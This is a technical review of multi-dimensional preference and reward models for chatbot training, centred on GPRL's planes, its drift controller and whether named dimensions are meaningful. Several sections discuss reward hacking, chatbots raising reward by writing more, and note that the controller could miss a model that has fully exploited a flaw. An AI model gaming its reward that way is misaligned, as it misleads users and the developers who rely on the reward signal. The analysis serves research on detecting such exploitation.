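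Four months earlier, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had used the same approach with rewards defined in advance. In one task, a format reward checked whether the output had the required structure, and a correctness reward compared the chatbot's calls to outside tools with the right ones. Each normalised score in GDPO therefore has a clear meaning, while in GPRL the meaning depends on what the planes represent.

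### The drift controller

A chatbot can sometimes raise its reward without giving better answers, for instance by writing more. This is called reward hacking. To detect it, GPRL tracks each plane's share of the total variance in the scores before normalisation, and compares the shares with those at the start of training:

drift = sum over planes of (current share × ln(current share / initial share))

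When drift exceeds 0.2, a controller lowers the weights of planes whose shares of the variance have grown and raises the others. It also strengthens the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. If the three planes started with equal shares, one would have to reach about 65% to trigger the controller. Its weight would then fall from 1 to about 0.62 in one step, and the other two weights would rise to about 1.19.

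The controller could miss a chatbot that has fully exploited a flaw. If all eight answers were equally long-winded, they would hardly differ in a plane that tracks length. That plane's share of the variance would fall, and the controller would give it more weight.

Umer and colleagues also prove that an answer that improves in one plane and gets worse in the others receives a lower total score if the weighted losses exceed the gain. This follows from adding up the scores, so a single reward that added up the same qualities would have the same property. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) even argue informally that preference models are easier to exploit than ordinary reward models.

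### A large gain on AlpacaEval

The table compares GPRL with ordinary GRPO, which used a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size (8B) trained on the same comparisons. Both chatbots started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has a length-controlled win rate of about 22.6%.

| Measure | Bradley–Terry reward | GPRL, three planes |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 41.92% | 56.51% |
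| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 40.51% | 48.33% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, average answer length | 1,893 | 1,600 |
| Arena-Hard v2, win rate on 500 difficult prompts | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.69 | 8.33 |
| WildBench, out of 100 | 35.41 | 37.98 |

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, planes led to longer answers and usually to lower length-controlled win rates. GPRL improved the win rate with shorter answers. (Umer and colleagues give lengths in tokens, but answers in training could have at most 512 tokens, so the unit may really be characters.)

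The advantage may be smaller for better chatbots. Starting from Google's Gemma-2-9B, GPRL reached 74.31%, compared with a published 72.4% for SimPO, an earlier method.

Most of the gain over the Bradley–Terry reward came with the second and third planes:

| Planes | Length-controlled win rate, 2B preference model | 8B preference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.92% | 44.21% |
| 2 | 47.30% | 51.86% |
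| 3 | 51.08% | 56.51% |
| 4 | 50.62% | 56.18% |
| 6 | 49.81% | 55.74% |

Umer and colleagues attribute the peak at three planes to the training data, which they think reflect a few facets of quality. The evidence for exactly three is weak. With the 8B model, the results for three, four and six planes differ by less than a point, and each comes from a single training run. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone could explain differences this small.

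### What else could explain the gain

Extra planes did little to improve the preference model's accuracy. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, a second plane slightly lowered the General Preference Model's score on RewardBench, but in GPRL it raised the chatbot's win rate by more than seven points. The gain probably comes from how GPRL uses the planes in training rather than from better predictions of what people prefer.

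The size of the training signal is one possible cause. If each plane has a weight of 1, the signal's standard deviation is 1 with one plane and about 1.73 with three uncorrelated planes, and it approaches 3 if the three planes largely agree. The penalty for moving away from the original chatbot starts at the same strength regardless of the number of planes, so it is weaker relative to the signal when there are more of them. Liu and colleagues rescale the sum a second time to prevent this, but Umer and colleagues describe no such step.

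Normalising each plane separately also matters. When Umer and colleagues divided the scores in all planes by a single standard deviation, the win rate fell from 56.51% to 52.34%, and the average length rose from 1,600 to 2,104. They think this happened because a plane that correlates with length could dominate again, but they did not measure which plane that was.

Without the controller, the win rate after three epochs (passes through the prompts) was 52.84%. The difference grew with further training:

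| Epoch | Without controller | With controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.74% | 49.83% |
| 2 | 55.92% | 53.96% |
| 3 | 52.84% | 56.51% |
| 4 | 51.46% | 56.84% |
| 5 | 47.82% | 56.47% |

The result after three epochs is puzzling because drift in the run without the controller was 0.11 at that point, well below the 0.2 threshold that activates the controller. Raising the threshold to 0.4 still gave 55.62%, almost three points more than having no controller. Perhaps drift briefly rose above these thresholds earlier in training. Otherwise, the controller would never have activated, and the difference would reflect chance variation between runs.

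By the fifth epoch, drift without the controller had reached 0.27. The controller's benefit looks real, but it may not come from reweighting the planes. The controller also multiplies the penalty by 1.5 at each step while drift is above the threshold, so the penalty can rise from 0.01 to its maximum of 0.20 in eight steps. A stronger penalty alone might have prevented the late decline. Umer and colleagues switched off both parts of the controller together, and they don't report giving the Bradley–Terry baseline a stronger penalty when it began to decline.

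### Three names in a footnote

Umer and colleagues say that each of the three planes captures a roughly separate contrast. In a footnote, they give the examples of helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

General Preference Reinforcement Learning doesn't explain how the names were chosen. It reports no correlations with other ratings, no examples of answers that score high or low in a plane, no tests with edited answers, and no separate benchmark scores for factual accuracy or safety. The largest gains in single categories were in coding on MT-Bench and in math and data analysis on WildBench, which a reader wouldn't expect from any of the names.

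It is also unclear what "against" means here. If a plane's two coordinates were helpfulness and verbosity, the cross product would be

advantage of x over y = (x's helpfulness × y's verbosity) − (x's verbosity × y's helpfulness)

Two answers with zero verbosity would then tie, even if one was far more helpful. Alternatively, the answers might lie along a line with the most helpful at one end and the most verbose at the other. The plane would then give an ordinary ranking, and moving towards the helpful end would always be an improvement.

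The names affect how much protection the controller appears to offer. Umer and colleagues write that if the chatbot starts to exploit verbosity, the controller will lower the verbosity plane's weight and shift the incentive back to neglected qualities such as factuality and safety. But if verbosity is spread over all three planes, lowering one plane's weight also lowers the weight of whatever else it contains, possibly including accuracy.

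### Same preferences, different training signal

The abstract describes the plane weights as context-dependent, but in the table of settings for the main results, every plane has a weight of 1 and the component that would adjust the weights to the prompt is listed as disabled. As in Colonel Blotto, three planes of equal weight can be mixed without changing any prediction. The changes that leave predictions the same have nine dimensions, of which six mix the planes and three only rotate each plane within itself.

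Requiring every embedding to have length 1 doesn't remove this freedom, because mixing preserves length. With unequal weights, that requirement would determine the planes, given enough variety in the answers. The preference model's training depends only on the total score for each pair, so it doesn't favor one mixture over another. The mixture could differ from prompt to prompt.

Rotating within a plane leaves that plane's scores unchanged, but mixing planes changes their scores. Because GPRL normalises each plane separately, how the planes are mixed affects what the chatbot learns.

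Suppose a preference model happened to separate helpfulness from accuracy. In plane 1, helpful answers are at (0.4, 0.8) and unhelpful ones at (−0.4, 0.8). In plane 2, accurate answers are at (0.4, 0.2) and inaccurate ones at (−0.4, 0.2). All answers are at the origin in plane 3. Each of the first two planes then works like a Bradley–Terry rating, with helpfulness counting four times as much as accuracy.

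We can mix planes 1 and 2 by replacing each answer's points in them with the sum and difference of those points, each divided by √2. For a group of four answers, one of each kind, the training signals are as follows.

| Answer | Average total score | Signal with original planes | Signal with mixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and accurate | 0.53 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 + 0 = 1.41 |
| Helpful but inaccurate | 0.32 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 1.41 = 1.41 |
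| Unhelpful but accurate | −0.32 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 − 1.41 = −1.41 |
| Unhelpful and inaccurate | −0.53 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1.41 + 0 = −1.41 |

Training with the original planes rewards accuracy as much as helpfulness. Mixing the planes makes training reward helpfulness but not accuracy, although the preference model's prediction for every pair of answers stays exactly the same. The mixing also changes what the controller measures, reducing plane 1's share of the variance from 94% to 74%.

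If all scores had one common standard deviation, mixing could change only the overall size of the signal. But GPRL normalises each plane separately, so the effect of this step, which gained it four points, depends on which planes the preference model happened to learn.

### Could training settle on stable planes anyway?

The data don't determine the planes, but the training procedure may favour some of them. Adam, the usual algorithm for training neural networks, adapts its step size to each parameter separately, so it doesn't treat all mixtures alike. The random starting values may also favour some mixtures. Different runs might therefore arrive at similar planes. With plain gradient descent and starting values that favour no direction, every mixture would be equally likely.

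If the planes were stable across runs, they could be named, but their stability wouldn't show that these three names are right. For example, a plane could combine accuracy with confident tone in every run.

GPRL's performance does not depend on the names given to its planes, because the program never uses them. A chatbot trained with planes called 1, 2 and 3 would have the same win rate, so the high win rate is no evidence that the planes stand for helpfulness, accuracy or safety.

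### How to test the names

Other researchers would probably have to rebuild the preference model first, because Umer and colleagues' code does not appear to be public. They promise to release it at an address given in the abstract, but the third version's abstract contains none. Zhang and colleagues' code is public, so training a similar model with three equally weighted planes should be possible.

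The most basic test is to train the preference model several times from different random starts. Because rotations within a plane are arbitrary, researchers should compare each plane's scores for the same pairs of answers instead of its coordinates. If the planes from two runs match, even in a different order, they are stable. If they match only after the planes from one run are mixed together, the runs learned the same preferences but divided them up differently, and researchers shouldn't name the individual planes.

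Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models based on Zhang and colleagues' design, with different random starts and separate portions of the data, but compared only the models' total predictions. The average prediction matched a language-model judge's choice in 75.7% of new comparisons. Agreement was 92.0% for the tenth of comparisons on which the five models differed least, and 59.4% for the tenth on which they differed most. Comparing the planes in such models could also show whether the same ones recur, although a mismatch might be due to the different data.

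If the planes are stable, the next step is to compare them with separate ratings, such as those in UltraFeedback, which supplied the prompts for GPRL. If plane 2 represents accuracy, its scores should correlate more strongly with differences in truthfulness than with differences in helpfulness or word count, and more strongly than the other planes' scores do. Some planes will probably match a rating by chance, so researchers should choose the names using one half of the data and test them on the other.

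They could then edit one attribute at a time. Replacing a correct date with a wrong one, while keeping the answer's length and tone the same, should move the answer in the accuracy plane. Padding the answer with empty sentences should move it in the verbosity plane. Because of the unit-length rule, each edit may also change the answer's distance from the origin in the other planes, but its angle in those planes should stay the same.

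Finally, researchers could mix the planes at random before training the chatbot by multiplying all embeddings by a random unitary matrix, which leaves every total preference unchanged. They would repeat the training with several such matrices and, for comparison, run it several times with the original planes. If the win rates were about the same, GPRL would work equally well with planes that nobody had reason to name. If the original planes consistently did better, they would have some special role in training, which the comparisons with ratings and edited answers could help to identify. The experiment would need fairly little hardware, since one machine with eight GPUs is enough for each main run.

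## Reward models built around named attributes

Umer and colleagues named the planes of their preference model after fitting it and published no measurements to support the names. Other researchers tried to make the dimensions readable, either by collecting ratings of named qualities or by searching preference data for patterns and checking what those patterns track. The same four tests apply to their dimensions: whether the data determine the dimension, whether it recurs in a refit, whether it tracks a separately measured attribute, and whether it is the only dimension that responds when that attribute changes.

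### One score per named quality

The most direct approach is to ask raters about each quality separately. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, gives every answer 19 scores, including honesty, correctness, safety, verbosity and code readability. Wang and colleagues froze a Bradley–Terry reward model with eight billion parameters and trained a linear layer on top to predict ratings from eight datasets. About 200 people in the United States rated one dataset and GPT-4 rated another, UltraFeedback, so ArmoRM has two "helpfulness" scores, one for each set of raters.

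A gate combines the scores into one number, using weights that depend on the prompt and add up to 1. It can put more weight on safety when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on about a million comparisons.

ArmoRM passes the first test because the ratings determine the axes. Mixing the honesty score with the helpfulness score would make the model worse at predicting both ratings. ArmoRM should also do well on the third test, but Wang and colleagues do not report how accurately each score predicts ratings of new answers. They report a combined RewardBench score of 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model they started from. Extra training data may explain part of that gain. They describe no refits and no experiments with edited answers.

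A score labelled as one attribute can still track another. Most of ArmoRM's scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, choosing the multiple that made the correlation zero across UltraFeedback. This correction can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so if complete answers are both longer and more helpful, it penalises completeness too. The correlation may also return on other prompts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found such corrections often overshoot. The paper uses a cleaner check, based on correct answers to school maths questions. Making such an answer wordier leaves it correct, so any resulting change in reward must come from the wording.

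In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), the "helpfulness" reward for one set of experiments is the number of words divided by 150, capped at 1. A 75-word answer scores 0.5 whether or not it is helpful. The paper calls this a proxy and cites earlier work in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

Later models keep the named scores but use them differently. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains attribute scores and an overall preference score on one shared network. Its theory assumes that the attributes, taken together, correlate positively with overall preference. This is reasonable because good answers tend to be good in several ways, but it also means every score may reflect the same general impression of quality. *VRM* (2026) uses ratings of several attributes to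 train hidden weights that determine how much each objective counts. ODIN (2024), as described in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), splits the reward into quality and length parts, then discards the length part when training the chatbot.

*BiasReducer* (2026) comes closest to passing the fourth test. It uses differences in word count to train one dimension to represent length, then uses longer and shorter rewrites of answers to learn how that dimension responds. It also treats confidence and sycophancy as attributes, but length is easier because a program can count words.

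### Principal components of preference data

Detailed ratings are expensive, so in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025), Luo, Yang and colleagues tried to extract dimensions from ordinary comparisons. For each of 550,000 pairs of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's embedding from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis of these differences gave 2,048 directions for a 2B model and 4,096 for an 8B model. Each direction can serve as a reward head, which scores an answer by its position along that direction.

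To find out what the heads captured, Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 on comparisons about particular qualities and noted which head did best. These are the results for the 2B model:

| Quality | Ordinary single score | Best of 100 heads | Which head |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 (tied) |
| Humour and entertainment | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |
| Narrative and storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
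| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |

Head 9 could be called "humour" or "user-friendliness", but it may track an informal tone that suits both. Choosing the best of 100 heads on the same comparisons also inflates the results. With 80 comparisons, the best of 100 heads with random outputs would score about 64%. Head 9 scores far above that on humour, so it must track something related to humour. Luo and colleagues did not examine each head. They leave most unnamed and warn that their method does not control what a head represents.

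The components also depend very little on which answer people preferred. Principal component analysis uses products of pairs of coordinates, and swapping the winner and the loser reverses the sign of both coordinates, so their product stays the same. Analysts usually subtract the average difference first, in which case the choice of winners affects the components only through that average. The components therefore mainly describe how the answers in a dataset differ, and even a major component may capture a difference that no judge cares about.

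Heads with no meaning can also be useful. Luo and colleagues adapted their 2B model to each quality by weighting 100 heads, each a principal component, according to five example comparisons. This raised average accuracy from 71.4% with a single score to 90.0%. Using 100 random directions instead gave up to 84.8%, so most of the gain did not require principal components. With the 8B model, however, random directions gained at most 3 points, compared with 9 for principal components.

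The components pass the first test only by convention. Requiring the directions to be perpendicular and ordering them by variance makes each one unique except for its sign, as long as no two variances are equal. The benchmark results are partial evidence on the third test. Luo and colleagues don't report any refits on other data or any tests with edited answers.

### Something besides fit has to pick the axes

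In *Colonel Blotto*, planes of equal weight could be mixed without changing a prediction. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models allow even more mixing when many users share a set of directions. In the paper's model, all users share eight reward directions, and each user has eight weights. Any reversible mixing of the directions, combined with the opposite mixing of the weights, leaves every prediction the same.

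Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the quantities that the mixing leaves unchanged, which are each user's total direction and the direction shared by the whole population. When separate axes are needed, they suggest applying principal component analysis to the differences between users, followed by varimax. Varimax is a rotation that makes each loading (the number linking a direction to an axis) either large or close to zero where possible. This makes the axes easier to describe, but people's values may not be arranged that way.

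Eldagla and colleagues found little difference between individuals in two datasets that record who made each choice, PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, removing the individual part of every user's weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When they planted an artificial disagreement in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find strong individual differences, though it might miss weaker ones.

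The shared direction passes the first two tests fairly well. Its cosine similarity, where 1 means an identical direction, was 0.9999 between random starts and 0.86 between different splits of the data. Naming the direction was harder, because the name could depend on which language model wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in one quality, and used the average difference as that quality's direction. When they gave two language models the same instructions for six qualities, the two directions for each quality had an average similarity of only 0.67. For repetition, the similarity was −0.25, meaning the directions were partly opposite.

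Some qualities with different names also had nearly the same direction. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a similarity of 0.98, and five qualities in the collection spanned the equivalent of about 1.5 independent directions.

Eldagla and colleagues also fixed a formatting error in the public code for LoRe, an earlier method. The code formatted preferred answers as plain text but left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected ones. Before the fix, the model correctly predicted about 98% of held-out choices, and all its directions converged on this difference in punctuation. After the fix, accuracy fell to about 59%. Testing on held-out data had not revealed the problem because those data contained the same error.

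### Sparse features described in words

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use sparsity to pick the axes. Their sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, describes the difference between two answers with 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. GPT-5 writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs with high values on it. A smaller model then judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature.

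Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 sparse features passed this check. Only 4.9 of the 32 principal components did, which helps explain why components are hard to name. The average correlation for sparse features was only 0.33, partly because the judging model could choose only "first answer", "second answer" or "neither".

Some annotators had written down why they preferred an answer. A language model matched their explanation to at least one of the four active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The features also predicted choices reasonably well, scoring 0.672 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. An ordinary reward model scored 0.766.

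This is much better support than a name in a footnote. Movva and colleagues tested the descriptions on new pairs, as the third test requires, although a language model made the measurements. They also have some evidence on the second test, because the features on one dataset had similar descriptions when they changed the random start or the embedding model. However, they matched each feature to its nearest counterpart and compared the wording by eye. The first test depends on sparsity being the right assumption, and they don't prove that the features are unique.

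On the fourth test, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the features may correlate with choices without causing them. The closest they came to testing causation was an experiment that changed labels rather than answers. On LMArena, the current name of Chatbot Arena, answers that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues reversed the verdicts in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% without the reversal and 25% for guessing. The feature therefore identifies judgements that matter for safety, but the experiment does not separate the effect of refusal from that of everything else in those answers.

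A well-described feature may still be weak evidence about values. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability reduced an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings probably don't encode correctness, so honesty is even harder to find this way.

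Other researchers build sparse features into the reward model itself. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o labeled one feature as ethical considerations and another as structured, analytical content. *SparseRM* (2025) lists ten features that help predict truthful answers. Four concern whether a statement is correct, but others concern joking and concluding statements. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) objects that features learned separately from the reward need not be relevant to preferences. *SteerRM* (2026) selects features by intervention. It generates paired answers in different formats, finds the features that respond to format, and suppresses them when the reward model scores an answer. As with *BiasReducer*, the attribute closest to passing the fourth test is stylistic.

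### Starting from the words

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) names its dimensions before fitting people's choices, which reverses the usual order. A language model lists reasons for choosing each of two options and condenses them into named dimensions, such as privacy or moral integrity. The model then compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in an embedding that best matches those comparisons. The comparisons determine the axes, so the method passes the first test, but they are not independent evidence for the third because the same language model wrote the names.

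Named directions helped to predict human choices in experiments with moral dilemmas and films. About 150 people per experiment made 20 choices each, with no feedback about the dimensions. A model restricted to ten named directions predicted their choices better than one restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 points for the dilemmas and 6.8 points for the films. It also did at least as well as one using ten principal components, so readable axes need not reduce accuracy.

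Chatbot answers were harder to summarise. Fifteen named directions, including conciseness, clarity and depth, captured 6% of the variation among answers, about a seventh of what the best 15 directions could capture. The named directions also overlapped more than those for films or dilemmas. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test these directions on people's choices.

People's approval of a description was a poor guide to its accuracy. In one version of the film experiment, participants could confirm or delete what the model inferred from each choice. They clearly preferred the resulting profile of their tastes to one based on choices alone, but the edited profile predicted their choices no better. Asking annotators whether "honesty" sounds like the right name for a dimension would therefore not be enough to show that the name is accurate.

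### EigenBench: vectors for models and judges

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, start with a named value and have language models judge each other by it. For "universal kindness", for example, the judge reads eight criteria and decides which of two answers fits them better. The fit gives each answering model a list of numbers called its disposition, and each judge a list called its lens. Ignoring ties,

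log-odds that judge i prefers model j to model k = lens_i · (disposition_j − disposition_k)

Unlike a plane, this formula ranks the models consistently for each judge. EigenBench then combines the judgements into one score per model, giving more weight to judges that score well themselves.

Chang and colleagues prove that the data determine the probabilities behind these scores, but their proof does not cover the separate coordinates. These can be stretched or mixed as freely as the shared directions that Eldagla and colleagues studied.

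The choice of coordinates matters for the one axis that Chang and colleagues name. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to play 20 historical figures and plotted the lenses in two dimensions. Richard Feynman and Lenin were on the left and Pope Francis was on the right, so they called the pattern a "secular-to-sacred axis". A permitted change of coordinates can alter the lenses' order from left to right, but it can only preserve or reverse their order by angle, because they all lie within a quarter-turn of each other as seen from the origin. Chang and colleagues named the axis by looking at the plot and had no separate rating of how religious each character was. Two dimensions may also be too few for a varied group. With 37 models, predictions of new judgements kept improving up to about 30 dimensions.

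The overall scores are better supported than the coordinates. Five versions of a text describing conservatism, each written by a different language model, gave similar scores. The choice of prompts mattered more, moving one model's kindness score from 1468 to 1559. Seven people, including some of the researchers, also judged kindness, and their judgments differed from the language models' by an average distance of 0.313. Chang and colleagues report that the average distance between people was also 0.313, but their formula includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Without those zeros the average is 0.366, so the people agreed with the models slightly more than with each other. Each person judged only about 50 scenarios, so noise may explain part of the disagreement.

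In EigenBench, "kindness" is the criterion the judges were asked to apply rather than a dimension that emerged from the fit. The models' ratings of their own kindness produced a different ranking from the judges' ratings. Grok 4 gave itself full marks but came sixth of eight in the judges' ranking, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest mark and came third.

### Schwartz's circle as an outside measure

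A measure of values used to check a fitted dimension should come from a source other than the comparisons used to fit that dimension. The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing whether a component remains stable under resampling, works on new questions and predicts more than simple descriptions of people do. It also recommends validating value labels with people.

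Psychologists have measured values with questionnaires for decades. Shalom Schwartz defined values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". In 1992 he identified ten basic values from 56 questions answered by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, according to *Whose Values?* (2025). A refined version of his theory has 19 values, based on 57 questions answered by 6,059 people in ten countries.

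Schwartz analysed the answers with Smallest Space Analysis, which places two questions close together on a map if people who rate one as important tend to rate the other as important too. *Decision Support System for Technology Opportunity Discovery* (2026) reproduces a map based on 36 samples, in which the 56 questions form ten regions around a circle. Neighbouring regions, such as benevolence and universalism, contain compatible goals. Conflicting goals lie on opposite sides of the circle, with openness to change opposite conservation and concern for others opposite self-enhancement.

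The map's axes have no meaning of their own. Rotating it by 40° changes every coordinate but keeps every distance, so benevolence still lies next to universalism and opposite achievement. Rotation makes a fitted coordinate impossible to name, but it doesn't affect the theory, which is about which regions are neighbours and which are opposites. The borders between regions are partly a matter of choice, since Schwartz describes the circle as a continuum, like the colours, so it can be divided into ten values or 19.

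Values that conflict most sit opposite each other on Schwartz's map, but opposite items on a circle in a matchup plane tie. So a ring of chatbot answers in a preference model would not be evidence of Schwartz's structure, even if the two plots looked alike.

The evidence for Schwartz's circle is unusually broad. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Schwartz and Boehnke that tested the structure directly, and later support across cultures. The paper also tests whether the circle helps a program detect values in text, by comparing it with a circle that has the same 19 values in random order. A researcher who claimed to have found the circle in a reward model should use the same control and show that the real order fits better than shuffled ones.

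Some researchers have looked for Schwartz's circle of values inside language models. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), two principal components account for 72.5% of the variation among ten directions, one for each of Schwartz's values. They would account for about 22% if the directions were unrelated and equal in size. The components also group the values roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports a similar arrangement, based partly on t-SNE plots, which keep close neighbours together but can distort larger distances. Both studies began with Schwartz's list of values, and language models learn from human writing in which related values appear together. The results show that language models represent relationships between these concepts, but not that a preference model learns those relationships from people's choices.

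The questionnaires record what people consider important, which may differ from what they reward when comparing two answers. They also measure people, whereas a preference embedding describes an answer. Researchers could connect the two by giving annotators the questionnaire and checking whether those who value tradition, for instance, put more weight on a particular dimension of the embedding. This requires annotators to differ in stable ways, and Eldagla and colleagues found no useful individual differences in the Community Alignment dataset. Movva and colleagues found some in the same dataset, but the largest by far was whether people preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists.

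Schwartz's regions are also too broad for some distinctions that chatbot developers want. His original questionnaire puts "honest" and "helpful" under one value, benevolence, so developers cannot tell from a person's benevolence score whether a dimension stands for honesty or helpfulness.
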